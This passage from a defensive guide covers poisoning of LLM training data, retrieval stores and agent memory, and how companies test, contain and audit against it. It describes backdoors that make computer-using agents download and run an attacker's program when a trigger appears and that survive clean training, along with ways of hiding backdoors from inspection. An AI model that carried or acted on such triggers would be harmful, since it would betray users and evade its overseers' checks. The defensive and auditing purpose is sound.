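When Motwani let all untrusted memories expire after 20 sessions, planted items had less time to do harm, but the assistants also lost genuine facts. With both expiry and enforcement, 1% to 7% of requests needed a detail the assistant had lost or never saved. Details the user had confirmed did not expire, so confirmation is a natural point for review, provided that the user sees where the detail came from and doesn't simply click "yes".

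*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual method, in which each memory's trust score declines with age until the system ignores it. In the supplier example, the real policy may be three years old and the false one a day old, so scoring by age alone would favour the false policy.

Software that merges notes to save space can also damage good memories. In Motwani's tests without enforcement, merging a user's statement with an untrusted note made the result untrusted. The assistant then asked the user for the same detail again, or lost it when the merged note expired. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate fixed the problem.

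### Separation between customers

Many orchestration platforms serve several companies at once. If those companies share an index, a false document from one could appear in another's answers. A platform can give each company a separate index, or attach a company identifier to every passage and filter each search by it. The platform should take the identifier from the user's login rather than let the model choose it, because the model can make a mistake or follow an instruction in a document. Stored answers and agent memories need the same separation.

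This would stop the false policy from reaching the platform's other customers, but it would not protect the company that has the file in its own store.

### Deletion from indexes, caches and notes

Suppose the finance department finds the false policy on Tuesday and deletes the file. The index may still contain its passages if the connector imports new files but doesn't process deletions. A cache may still hold an answer to the clerk's question, and the assistant's note is still in memory. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, deleting an entry often leaves behind the summaries and embeddings that the system made from it.

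Deleting an indexed record usually stops it from being retrieved. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 trials of deleting records from five vector databases, which store embeddings. No deleted record appeared among the top 40 results afterwards. The remaining results shifted, which the paper treats as a trace of the deleted record. But some shift is inevitable when the first result disappears and another takes its place, so this is weak evidence that poison survives.

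*Lightfoot* (2026) describes a retrieval system with more thorough deletion. When a document is deleted, the system restores the index to what it would have been without the document, clears the document's passages from caches and invalidates any topic summary that included it. By default, the system also removes log lines that cite the document. A company investigating poisoning should copy those lines before deleting the document, because they show which answers used the false policy.

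Source labels also make it possible to find the notes an assistant saved from a document. When Motwani withdrew every document with a planted item, 67% to 93% of the planted items that undefended assistants had saved were still in memory, because the notes didn't record their source. When the notes had labels, no planted items remained. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine notes this also removed.

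Even this may miss indirect traces. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied private facts that users asked an assistant to forget. After the researchers deleted the statements and everything derived from them, a model could still work out between 85% and 99% of the facts from other surviving records. The researchers had deliberately created many traces of each fact, whereas a false policy would leave traces only where people or software had acted on it. The finance department should therefore also check emails, supplier records and payments made since the upload.

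Deleting the policy also won't remove the wrong answer from the conversation log, which the company may later use to fine-tune a model. If the log includes the identifiers of the passages and memories behind each answer, the training job can exclude every answer that used the false policy. Without those identifiers, the company has to search the log by wording and may miss answers that state the rule in other words.

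## Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoning

Data controls can fail, so a company also has to test the finished model. Sometimes the model is all it can test, because it bought the model from a supplier or because an insider deleted the poisoned records before anyone looked at them. Testing can also reveal poison that no filter detects, which is one reason Draganov and colleagues recommend model audits after their work on Phantom Transfer.

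A released model may already have been poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and that users could then bypass R1's safeguards. If that account is right, the company's tests before release missed the problem.

### What each test needs

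| Test | What the tester needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions after every retraining | A secret set of questions, and answers from a trusted version | Behaviour that none of the questions sets off |
| Comparison with an earlier version | A trusted earlier version, and the same inputs for both | Poison that both versions learned |
| Search for hidden triggers | A description of the feared behaviour, and computing power for millions of answers | Long triggers, and triggers that depend on meaning |
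| Inspection of internal activity | The model's weights, and specialists who can interpret them | Backdoors that barely affect activity on ordinary inputs |
| Questioning by another model | A trusted auditing model, and a list of concerns | Backdoors whose trigger the auditing model never uses |

Fixed questions should test what an attacker might want to change as well as the model's general ability. For the shopping assistant, they should ask about known faults in every brand of car seat. Like data filters, the questions should be kept secret from anyone who could tailor poison to them. The set also has to be large, so that real changes can be told apart from chance. A fall from 60% to 50% in the share of answers that mention the faulty buckle could well be chance with 100 questions, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

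Comparing versions of a model is hard because retraining changes many answers for harmless reasons. A cleaner experiment is to train two new models, one with the suspect batch and one without it. This is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining. Testers can also compare the two models' internal activity. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reviews research reporting that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces there.

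Banerjee and Aarne think that testing only a model's answers is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor, and that inspecting its weights and internal activity can often find what those tests miss. They want developers to run both kinds of test at every checkpoint, including during the later stages of training. A company that rents a model over the internet can't inspect its weights or internal activity, because the supplier keeps the weights.

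In automated questioning, an auditing model invents situations, holds long conversations with the suspect model and reports anything odd. It needs access only to the suspect model's answers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that some tampered models will say that someone modified them if asked in the right way. Questioning is therefore a sensible first step, but a model's denial of tampering does not count as a pass.

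### A backdoor that survived clean training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that an ordinary release test can reveal little. They built agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The team then trained the models further on clean data in three stages, which used examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program could mark.

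The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when its input contained a trigger. One trigger was an unusual string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. For prompts containing a trigger, the table shows the share on which the fully trained agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The figures are for the more effective of two poison designs.

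| Model size | Ordinary file path | Unusual string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. When given the file path, the largest model showed the backdoored behaviour 92.0% of the time after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The behaviour was rare before these stages because the model had not yet learned to respond as an agent. A developer who searched for the backdoor straight after pretraining could therefore have missed it, even with the right trigger.

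Ordinary tests showed almost no difference between poisoned and clean models. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After all training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the harmful command on one set of tasks and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the others.

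A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help. Testers would do better to use inputs containing the real folder, project and customer names from the environment where the agent will work. They don't need to guess a trigger exactly, because Hu and colleagues found that file paths absent from the poisoned data activated the backdoor as well as those the model had seen in training.

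Testers also need to repeat each prompt. If a prompt triggers the behaviour in 2% of attempts, running it 32 times gives a 48% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Even a careful release test covers only a tiny part of what users will type. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what a deployed agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment, allowing only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work whatever the trigger is. They offer less protection against an assistant that gives biased advice, because there is no dangerous command to block.

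The study tested only small models, and the harmful behaviour was always nearly the same command. In one run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the unusual string triggered that behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with model size in every configuration, but they have not tested this.

### ToxScreen and the search for triggers

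ToxScreen, released in July 2026, tests whether someone can find a backdoor's trigger without being told what it is. It contains about 800 models with planted backdoors and between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some models obey harmful requests, some label harmful text as safe, and some answer in a very negative tone. Others disparage a particular person whenever that person is mentioned.

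The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and can't be sure the model is poisoned. An auditor examining a model from a public website would be in much the same position.

Hughes and colleagues compared four search methods. The simplest is a look-up, in which the tester adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the feared behaviour follows. This requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The other three use gradients to construct text that brings out the behaviour.

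The look-up ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. The gradient methods never found a trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safeguards in general.

The look-up's results are a best case, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A real tester couldn't be sure the list included it. Longer triggers are also impractical to search for, because 24,000 tokens can form about 14 trillion three-token sequences.

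False detections were common as well. A typical harmless token made one Llama model with 8 billion weights obey 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to judge whether text was safe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. In another Qwen model, 344 false candidates ranked above the real trigger. A tester can reasonably refuse to release a model that behaves like this, but can't conclude that someone planted a backdoor in it.

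Hughes and colleagues reduced the false detections with a filter that examines the model's internal workings. It measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the weights' influence on the behaviour, and computes

ratio = strength with the candidate / strength without it

Real triggers tended to suppress this link, while jailbreaks did not. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false ones and kept nearly all the real triggers. The researchers give 0.70 as the cut-off elsewhere, so testers should check the threshold on their own models before relying on it.

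The backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10% compared with matching clean models. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5%. Backdoors that made models obey harmful requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the models' tone raised it. Hu and colleagues found no such shift in their benchmarks, but they did not report TruthfulQA, and their poison made up 0.1% of a huge pretraining corpus rather than the usual 10% of a small fine-tuning set in ToxScreen. Detecting the shift also requires a clean model for comparison, which a company retraining its own model may have but the tester in ToxScreen does not.

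The models that disparage one person are the hardest to catch by searching for triggers, because no special word triggers the behaviour and the tester has to suspect the right person first. An assistant that quietly favours one brand of car seat would present the same problem. Asking a fixed set of questions about every brand would be a better test.

An attacker can also try to hide a backdoor from tests of a model's internal activity. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activity on ordinary inputs close to that of a clean model. This worked for some of the smaller models with a negative-tone backdoor, which still responded to the trigger about 68% of the time on average. But the training mostly kept models from learning backdoors that suppress refusals, and it badly damaged the models with 8 billion weights.

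### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger could remove a different backdoor and hope the unknown one disappears with it. Bouger and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Each model had eight backdoors, which changed the language, tone or capitalisation of its output or made it write a fixed sentence.

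The team inserted one trigger into ordinary text and left the text after it unchanged. Training on this text taught the model to ignore the trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one for French, as did removing the backdoors for capitalisation. Training for the same number of steps on text without triggers removed none of the backdoors. The method also worked on some backdoors that had been in a model since pretraining.

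A defender could use this by planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it. But the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. The harmful command in Hu and colleagues' study is also fixed text, so the method may be weakest against that sort of attack. All eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words. The models may simply have learned to ignore such odd groups of words, and a trigger that is an ordinary file path would look nothing like them. The defender also can't confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, because testing for it requires its trigger.

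Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *BackFlush*, adding new material to a model and then making the model unlearn it. They report that attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time afterwards and that accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%. Their detection method relies on a poisoned model learning a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does, so it needs a clean model for comparison.

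Deleting parts of the network is a cruder option. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, which are the components that relate words to each other. The success rate of attacks on refusals fell from about 21% to about 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the tone, removing 90% of the network made the attack more successful and reduced the models' scores on that test to about chance.

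### Containing the damage

Suppose a tester finds in May that the shopping assistant recommends one brand of car seat despite many complaints about it. The team must first preserve the evidence by copying the model, the dataset version, the pipeline code, the logs and the answers that revealed the problem, and recording a hash of each. It must also stop any scheduled deletion of old records. Engineers should keep the false reviews, even though they will want to delete them at once, because those reviews are the best guide to finding others like them.

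Next, the company pauses retraining, because a scheduled job could otherwise train another model on the same data. The pause has to cover every workflow that reads the affected data store. It also has to cover the collection of conversations for later training, because those conversations may include the poisoned model's answers.

The company can then protect users by returning to an earlier version of the model, after checking its hash against the signed record. The most recent earlier version may also be poisoned. If the false reviews arrived in January, April's model probably learned from them too. The company should run the test that exposed the problem on each older version and choose one that passes and was trained before the attacker could first have got in. If no such version exists, it may have to turn the feature off.

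Investigators then trace the records back to the account, supplier or login that introduced them, and check everything else from the same origin. They also use the links between dataset and model versions to find every dataset that includes the records, every model trained on those datasets, and every model fine-tuned from one of those models.

The company should also trace what the affected models produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent that its developer discovers after nine months. By then the agent has written code for banks and government agencies, and nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. A real case might be much smaller, but synthetic training data, product descriptions and automated decisions can all outlast the model that made them.

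When an investigation begins with bad model behaviour instead of a bad record, provenance records and access logs are a better starting point than influence functions, which try to estimate which training records caused the behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced influence functions fail to identify those records reliably.

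### Why deleting the records does not repair the model

Deleting a poisoned record from the dataset doesn't undo the changes it made to the model's weights. An engineer can't simply subtract those changes either, because every later update started from weights the poison had already altered.

The dependable repair is to go back to weights saved before the model was trained on the poisoned data and train again without that data. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can start again from the pretrained model, which may take hours or days. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, and everything after it.

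Machine unlearning aims to match the result of retraining with less computation, by adjusting the existing weights to remove the influence of chosen records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods against several kinds of poison in a small image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. The task was easier than any real company would face, because each method started with a full list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

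No method removed every kind of poison. The methods worked best against crude sabotage of the image classifier, where 750 poisoned pictures had cut accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining reached. The same method usually failed against targeted attacks. Some methods did harm. For example, retraining only the last layers of the sabotaged classifier cut its accuracy to about 50%.

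Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned records move the weights further than the same number of clean records, so undoing the change takes more work. They also move the weights in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. This may help explain why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training. These unlearning tests used old, small models, so the results don't rule out better methods for current ones, but they give a company no reason to skip retraining.

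Retraining can also fail if the company hasn't found all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training data for image classifiers. Removing 80% of the poisoned pictures and retraining was not enough to repair the models. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, removing that share would leave 100 poisoned ones.

One unlearning method, which weakens the weights most important to the identified poison, removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned pictures identified. But it failed completely when the poison consisted of swapped labels, and it reduced the model's overall accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

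A company that has found some false reviews should therefore consider removing everything from the same accounts, supplier or period, including records that look clean. Losing some good data is usually better than paying for a second training run and finding the same fault afterwards.

### Retraining, retesting and notification

Before retraining, the company has to close the route the attacker used, or the next dataset may contain the same poison. It then approves the cleaned dataset as a new version and trains only on that version.

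The retest should include the inputs that exposed the problem and variations on them. In ToxScreen, a backdoor that responded to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A retest that used only the original phrase could miss such a backdoor after a partial repair. Testers should also add the inputs that exposed the problem to the fixed questions, so that every future version has to pass them.

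A test that only checks whether the model retains the deleted records can miss poison that still affects the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a standard test of this kind made most of the unlearning methods they evaluated look successful, while a more sensitive one showed that the poison still influenced the model. The company therefore needs to test for the harmful behaviour itself.

Other people may need to act before the new model is ready. Customers who use the affected version need the version number, the dates it was in service, a description of the fault and instructions for switching versions. Anyone who received the dataset needs its hash and a list of the bad records. The supplier also needs to know, unless investigators think someone there was responsible and want to secure evidence first. Shoppers who bought a faulty seat on the assistant's advice may need a safety warning.

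Some notices have legal deadlines. In the European Union, unlawful alteration of personal data can count as a data breach. A company must normally report a breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Contracts may set shorter deadlines, so the company should send the facts it has and add to them later.

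### Staff training and rehearsals

Staff need training on poisoning that suits their roles, which a general course on passwords and phishing does not provide. Customer service workers may be the first to notice poisoning, when several people complain about the same strange answer. They need to know that an odd answer can be a security problem and where to report it. Data labellers need to recognise suspicious patterns in their work, and engineers need to know why they must not clean up a dataset during an investigation. Staff on duty overnight need to know who can stop a training run or withdraw a model.

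A rehearsal shows whether the recovery plan works. The organiser might announce that a batch from January was bad, then ask the team to list every affected model, restore a trusted version on a test system and draft a notice to customers. The team should use the real records and backups, because a discussion alone won't reveal that the backup fails to load or that the only person with the signing key is away.

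Banerjee and Aarne propose a larger exercise for frontier developers, organised by the US government. Security companies would try to poison the models, while teams from the intelligence agencies would test the developers' infrastructure. A smaller company can run its own rehearsal and time how long it takes to find out which models used a poisoned batch. If that takes four days and the company retrains every night, four more models could train on the poisoned data before anyone knows which jobs to stop.

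## How an auditor tests the controls

An auditor of poisoning controls first agrees on a scope and traces the data. The auditor then assesses whether each control could work as designed, tests whether it worked over a period, judges the exceptions, and reports the results. Very little of this work involves searching for poisoned data.

The examples come from an audit of a fictional orchestration platform that imports product reviews, fine-tunes models on them and answers shoppers' questions. Between January and September 2026, the platform received 6,240 data deliveries.

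### Setting the scope and tracing the data

The audit scope lists the pipelines, the period and the criteria, including the agreed interpretation of how DSP-21 applies to retrieval stores and agent memories. A company can get a clean report by leaving out its weakest pipeline, so the auditor should list every exclusion in the report, with the reason. If the invented platform left out shoppers' ratings, for example, the audit would miss a source that strangers can write to.

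The auditor then needs a complete list of data sources and stores, which the company supplies and the auditor has to check. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't explain how to check it under DSP-21, but under AIS-14, its control on caches, it tells auditors to list every cache, including stores of embeddings, and compare the list with architecture documents, deployment files and data flow diagrams. The auditor can use the same method for poisoning by comparing the source register with the connectors' settings and the credentials the platform has issued. If a connector imports data from a source missing from the register, the auditor has a finding before any testing starts.

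A walkthrough shows how the parts fit together. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, describes it as following one transaction from its origin to the final records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. Here the auditor would follow one car-seat review from the shopping site to the answer a shopper receives, and question the people who handle it. It is better to ask the engineer on night duty what happens if the check crashes at three in the morning than to ask the manager whether staff check the data. HITRUST's *Testing Approach*, part of its handbook for assessors, warns that a walkthrough alone is usually not enough evidence.

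The auditor also records which company is responsible for each control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* contain ten DSP-21 checks that parallel those for orchestration platforms, with one difference. Auditors verify that a model provider applies sanitisation or a similar technique, but only that an orchestration platform "supports" one. A platform could therefore pass by offering a filter that every customer has switched off, so the auditor should find out who is supposed to switch it on and whether they did.

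### How strong each kind of evidence is

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with each applied to the claim "We check every delivery before training."

| Method | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the data engineer | The engineer may describe the policy instead of the practice |
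| Observation | Watches Tuesday's check | Staff may take more care with an auditor in the room |
| Inspection | Reads the policy and the log of past checks | A policy shows only an intention, and someone may have edited the log |
| Re-performance | Runs the check again on stored deliveries and compares the results | The check may be bad at finding poison |

The PCAOB wrote this ranking for financial audits, but nothing in it is specific to finance. The PCAOB doesn't accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works.

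Evidence from inspection varies in reliability. A log that the auditor exports directly from a separate logging system is much better evidence than a screenshot that an engineer chose and emailed. The log is weaker evidence if the engineers whose activity it records can edit it.

### Could the control work at all?

To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would work if competent staff operated it exactly as written. Suppose the platform's monitor raises an alert when the population stability index passes 0.1. As the earlier calculation showed, adding 250 documents to a source of 5,000 can move the index by as little as 0.017. The monitor would miss such an addition even if it ran perfectly every night, so the auditor would learn nothing more about this weakness from reading nine months of its logs. The monitor may still be useful for detecting larger changes, but the auditor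 has to look for another control that covers the small ones.

HITRUST requires companies to check data for poisoned samples. It has assessors look for a policy, a procedure, evidence that the company follows both, measurements of whether the check is effective, and a process for dealing with problems the measurements reveal. HITRUST doesn't name recall or the false positive rate, so the auditor should ask for both. A company that has never measured them doesn't know whether its check works, and the auditor can report this without running any tests.

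### The ten DSP-21 checks

The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of orchestration platforms ten checks under DSP-21. Checks 2 and 4 both concern finding and removing suspicious data, and checks 3, 7 and 10 all concern automated monitoring, so the table merges the ten checks into seven rows.

| Checks | Evidence to request | A test | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation (1) | Source register, intake decisions, results of hash checks | Pick deliveries from the storage log, recompute their hashes, and trace each one to an approval dated before first use | A connector imports a source that nobody registered |
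| Data quality checks and sanitisation (2, 4) | Filter settings, lists of removed records, measured recall and false positive rate | Run the filter again on a stored batch, then feed it seeded records | The filter is off for one workflow |
| Monitoring and alerts (3, 7, 10) | Baselines, thresholds and the reasons for them, alert history, silenced alerts | Recalculate one batch's measures; cause an alert in a test copy and time the response | Alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads |
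| Access controls (5) | Accounts with write permission, access logs, list of staff who have left | Try to change a test file from a read-only account | One shared account can write everywhere |
| Encryption (6) | Storage and network settings, encryption mode, list of people with access to keys | Alter an encrypted test file and see whether the software rejects it | The encryption hides data but doesn't detect changes |
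| Incident response (8) | The plan, rehearsal records, reports of past incidents | Name an old batch and ask for every model trained on it | The plan covers stolen data but not false data |
| Staff training (9) | Course material, attendance by role | Show staff some odd records and ask what they would do | Everyone took the same course on phishing |

The alliance sets no required recall, alert threshold or sample size for any of the ten. Two auditors could follow the guidelines and reach opposite conclusions about the same filter because one accepted a recall of 60% and the other wanted 95%. For AIS-13 (isolated environments for AI tools) and AIS-14, the alliance sets out a procedure with interviews, a verified list of components, a representative sample and an evaluation, but it doesn't specify the sample size. An auditor of DSP-21 can use the same procedure, and should agree the recall,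 alert threshold and sample size with the client in writing before testing starts, because afterwards both sides will know which numbers produce a pass.

Passing all ten checks doesn't show that a company has ten independent controls. The company could use the same dashboard as evidence for checks 3, 7 and 10, and a fault in that dashboard would make all three results wrong. The ten checks also don't include a test of the trained model. The auditor can add one, and has little excuse for leaving it out if the platform fine-tunes models.

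Testing DSP-20 and DSP-23 requires much of the same evidence, including change logs, version records and access lists. The US Government Accountability Office lets auditors use one statistical sample to test several controls (GAO, 2026). For each selected delivery, the auditor of the invented platform could check that someone registered the source, the hash matched, the filter ran and a second person approved the release.

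### What a sample can and cannot support

An auditor might hope to test the data directly by reading a random sample of it. Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the auditor reads 59. The chance of picking at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.15%

A clean sample is what the auditor would expect to see whether or not the dataset is poisoned. For a 95% chance of including one poisoned document, the sample has to be about

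ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000025) ≈ 120,000

documents. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. The reader also has to recognise the poison. If half of it looks innocent to a careful reader, the sample has to double to about 240,000.

The same 59 items go much further when the auditor samples the operation of a control. The auditor picks 59 of the platform's 6,240 deliveries at random and checks whether each one had a recorded pass from the validation check before it entered the approved store. If 5% of all the deliveries had broken that rule, the chance of picking 59 without a single exception would be

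0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

An auditor who samples 59 deliveries and finds no exceptions can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all deliveries broke the rule. The total number of deliveries hardly matters as long as it is large. Testing for the poison itself would take a much larger sample, because the auditor would be trying to rule out a rate of 0.0025% instead of 5%. A missing log entry is also much easier to spot than a plausible but false review. For these reasons auditors mostly test controls, and a clean result is evidence about how the company handled its data, not evidence that the data is free of poison.

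The 5% may be too high here, though. GAO generally uses it for financial and compliance work, where a few unapproved invoices do limited damage. On the invented platform, 5% would be 312 unchecked deliveries, and an attacker needs only one. If a dishonest engineer bypassed the check once in the nine months, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 1% chance of including that delivery. If a program can read the records, the auditor should compare every write to the approved store with the list of passes and approvals. Sampling is then best kept for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the reviewer looked at the changes before approving them.

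Recommended sample sizes vary. In GAO's tables for populations of more than 5,000, an auditor who tolerates a 5% deviation rate needs to test 45 items for 90% confidence, or 58 for 95%, and find no deviations. According to Wolf & Company's *Successful Sampling for HITRUST Certification*, HITRUST requires at least 25 items from any population of 250 or more for a manual control that operates as needed. By the same arithmetic as GAO's tables, an auditor who finds no deviations in 25 items can be 95% confident only that the deviation rate is below about 11%.

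The list an auditor samples from matters as much as the size of the sample. HITRUST's *Population Sampling* warns assessors not to use a source that contains only compliant items. Its example is testing whether computers have antivirus software by sampling from the antivirus program's own list. An auditor would make the same mistake by picking deliveries from the validation tool's results, because a delivery that skipped validation would not be there. The auditor should pick from the storage system's record of everything that arrived.

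HITRUST also requires samples of past activity to cover at least 90 days, so that a company can't pass by following its controls for only two weeks. The PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year, which makes the tests harder to prepare for.

For automated controls, HITRUST accepts the tool's configuration plus one example of the tool working. This is reasonable for a rule that behaves the same way every time, such as one that rejects short passwords, or for a hash check if nobody changed its configuration during the period. It isn't enough for a poisoning filter, which may catch one false review and miss the next. One caught record shows that the filter is switched on, but to measure how often it succeeds, the auditor needs many records already known to be poisoned or clean.

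### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor feeds harmless marked records through a control and counts how many the control catches. The auditor works in an isolated copy of the pipeline, with no connection to the real training jobs, the live retrieval store or customers. The auditor first compares hashes to confirm that the copy has the same code and settings as the original, because the company might, perhaps by accident, provide a copy with stricter settings.

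The auditor then prepares the test records, called seeds. A seed might be a review of a product that doesn't exist, containing an odd but meaningless phrase. The auditor keeps a private list of the seeds' hashes and leaves the text unlabelled, since the filter might learn to recognise a label. The seeds enter the pipeline by the usual route, mixed with ordinary records, and as few people as possible know when. Afterwards the auditor compares the filter's list of removed records with the private list, checks whether an alert reached the right person, and deletes the whole copy.

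Suppose the filter catches all 59 seeds. If its true recall on records of this kind were 95% or lower, it would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that its recall on such records is above about 95%.

A perfect score is much weaker evidence if the 59 seeds are of different kinds. If there are six kinds, with about ten seeds of each, catching all ten of one kind supports only the claim that recall for that kind is above 74%. An auditor who wants the stronger result for wrong labels, near-copies and odd phrases needs 59 seeds of each.

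The auditor also needs to test clean records to estimate the filter's false positive rate. If the filter lets through every record in a random sample of 300 clean ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The calculation applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the seeds, and nobody can draw a random sample of what future attackers will write. An auditor who seeded only made-up words would have given a perfect score to the word-count filter in Draganov and colleagues' tests, even though it missed all the poison about Israeli dishes. The audit report should therefore describe the seeds, for example "59 reviews containing an unfamiliar phrase", instead of stating that the filter detects poisoning.

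Seeded tests also work for other controls and usually need fewer items. To check whether a barrier exists, the auditor can change one character in a test file and see whether a training job stops, or upload a marked policy from an ordinary staff account and see whether it appears in the assistant's answers.

### Relying on a supplier's report

The invented platform fine-tunes a model that another company pretrained, and its auditor can't examine that company's data. Instead, the auditor usually reads a report by the supplier's own auditor. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls but doesn't certify that no breach took place. Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* explains that a Type I opinion covers only whether the controls were suitably designed, while a Type II opinion also covers whether they operated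 effectively over a period.

A SOC 2 report may not include any test aimed at poisoned data, so the auditor has to read the list of tests as well as the opinion. The auditor also has to check which system and dates the report covers. If the supplier's report ends in June and the platform's audit runs to September, nobody has tested the supplier's controls for the last three months. Suppliers often cover the gap with a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but the letter is no better as evidence than inquiry.

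The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 criteria, has proposed an update and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Buyers will therefore be reading reports under the old criteria for some time.

HITRUST lets a company "inherit" a control, which means taking credit for a supplier's work. Its AI certification has up to 44 requirements, and a company may inherit the check for poisoned samples in full if the supplier is solely responsible for it. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor uses an OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it, in a tool that analyses customer reviews. The vendor would probably want to inherit the security of the training data, which is sensible because it has no access to that data. But the resulting certificate contains no new evidence about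 the training data. The vendor also remains responsible for anything it adds to prompts from its own document store.

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers of the compliance automation company Delve, accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed without checking (*Delve*, 2026). The group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denied the allegations and, according to Infinity Compliance, said that it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors make the final decisions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed.

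These are allegations and don't concern data poisoning, but they suggest some simple precautions. The auditor can confirm that the firm that signed the report is licensed, and can look for details specific to the supplier, such as system names, sample sizes and exceptions. A long report on a complicated pipeline that lists no exceptions warrants a follow-up call.

### Judging exceptions and writing the finding

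If one of the 59 deliveries has no recorded pass, the auditor can no longer claim that fewer than 5% broke the rule, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is then about 8%. GAO doesn't allow auditors to extend the sample, say by another 20 deliveries, and then judge it by the ordinary tables. It wants them to consult a sampling specialist first. An auditor who keeps adding items until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad control by luck. If the auditor expects an exception, the plan should allow for it from the start. At 90% confidence, GAO's tables allow one deviation in a sample of 78, or two in 105.

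An item the auditor can't test also counts as a deviation, unless another procedure gives enough evidence about it. This rule is especially useful for poisoning, since a log entry may be missing because somebody deleted it.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. For poisoning, the reason for an exception often matters more than the number of exceptions. Three deliveries that skipped the check because of a network fault are a reliability problem, but a single delivery that skipped it because an engineer turned the check off for their own file is a possible attack, and the auditor should look at everything else that engineer released.

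The company may argue that another control made up for the failure. The PCAOB accepts this only if the other control is precise enough to have caught the same problem. A later hash check would not meet this standard, because it would only confirm that the unchecked file had not changed.

GAO lists the elements of a finding as condition, cause, criteria, possible effect and recommendation. The finding below is for the invented platform.

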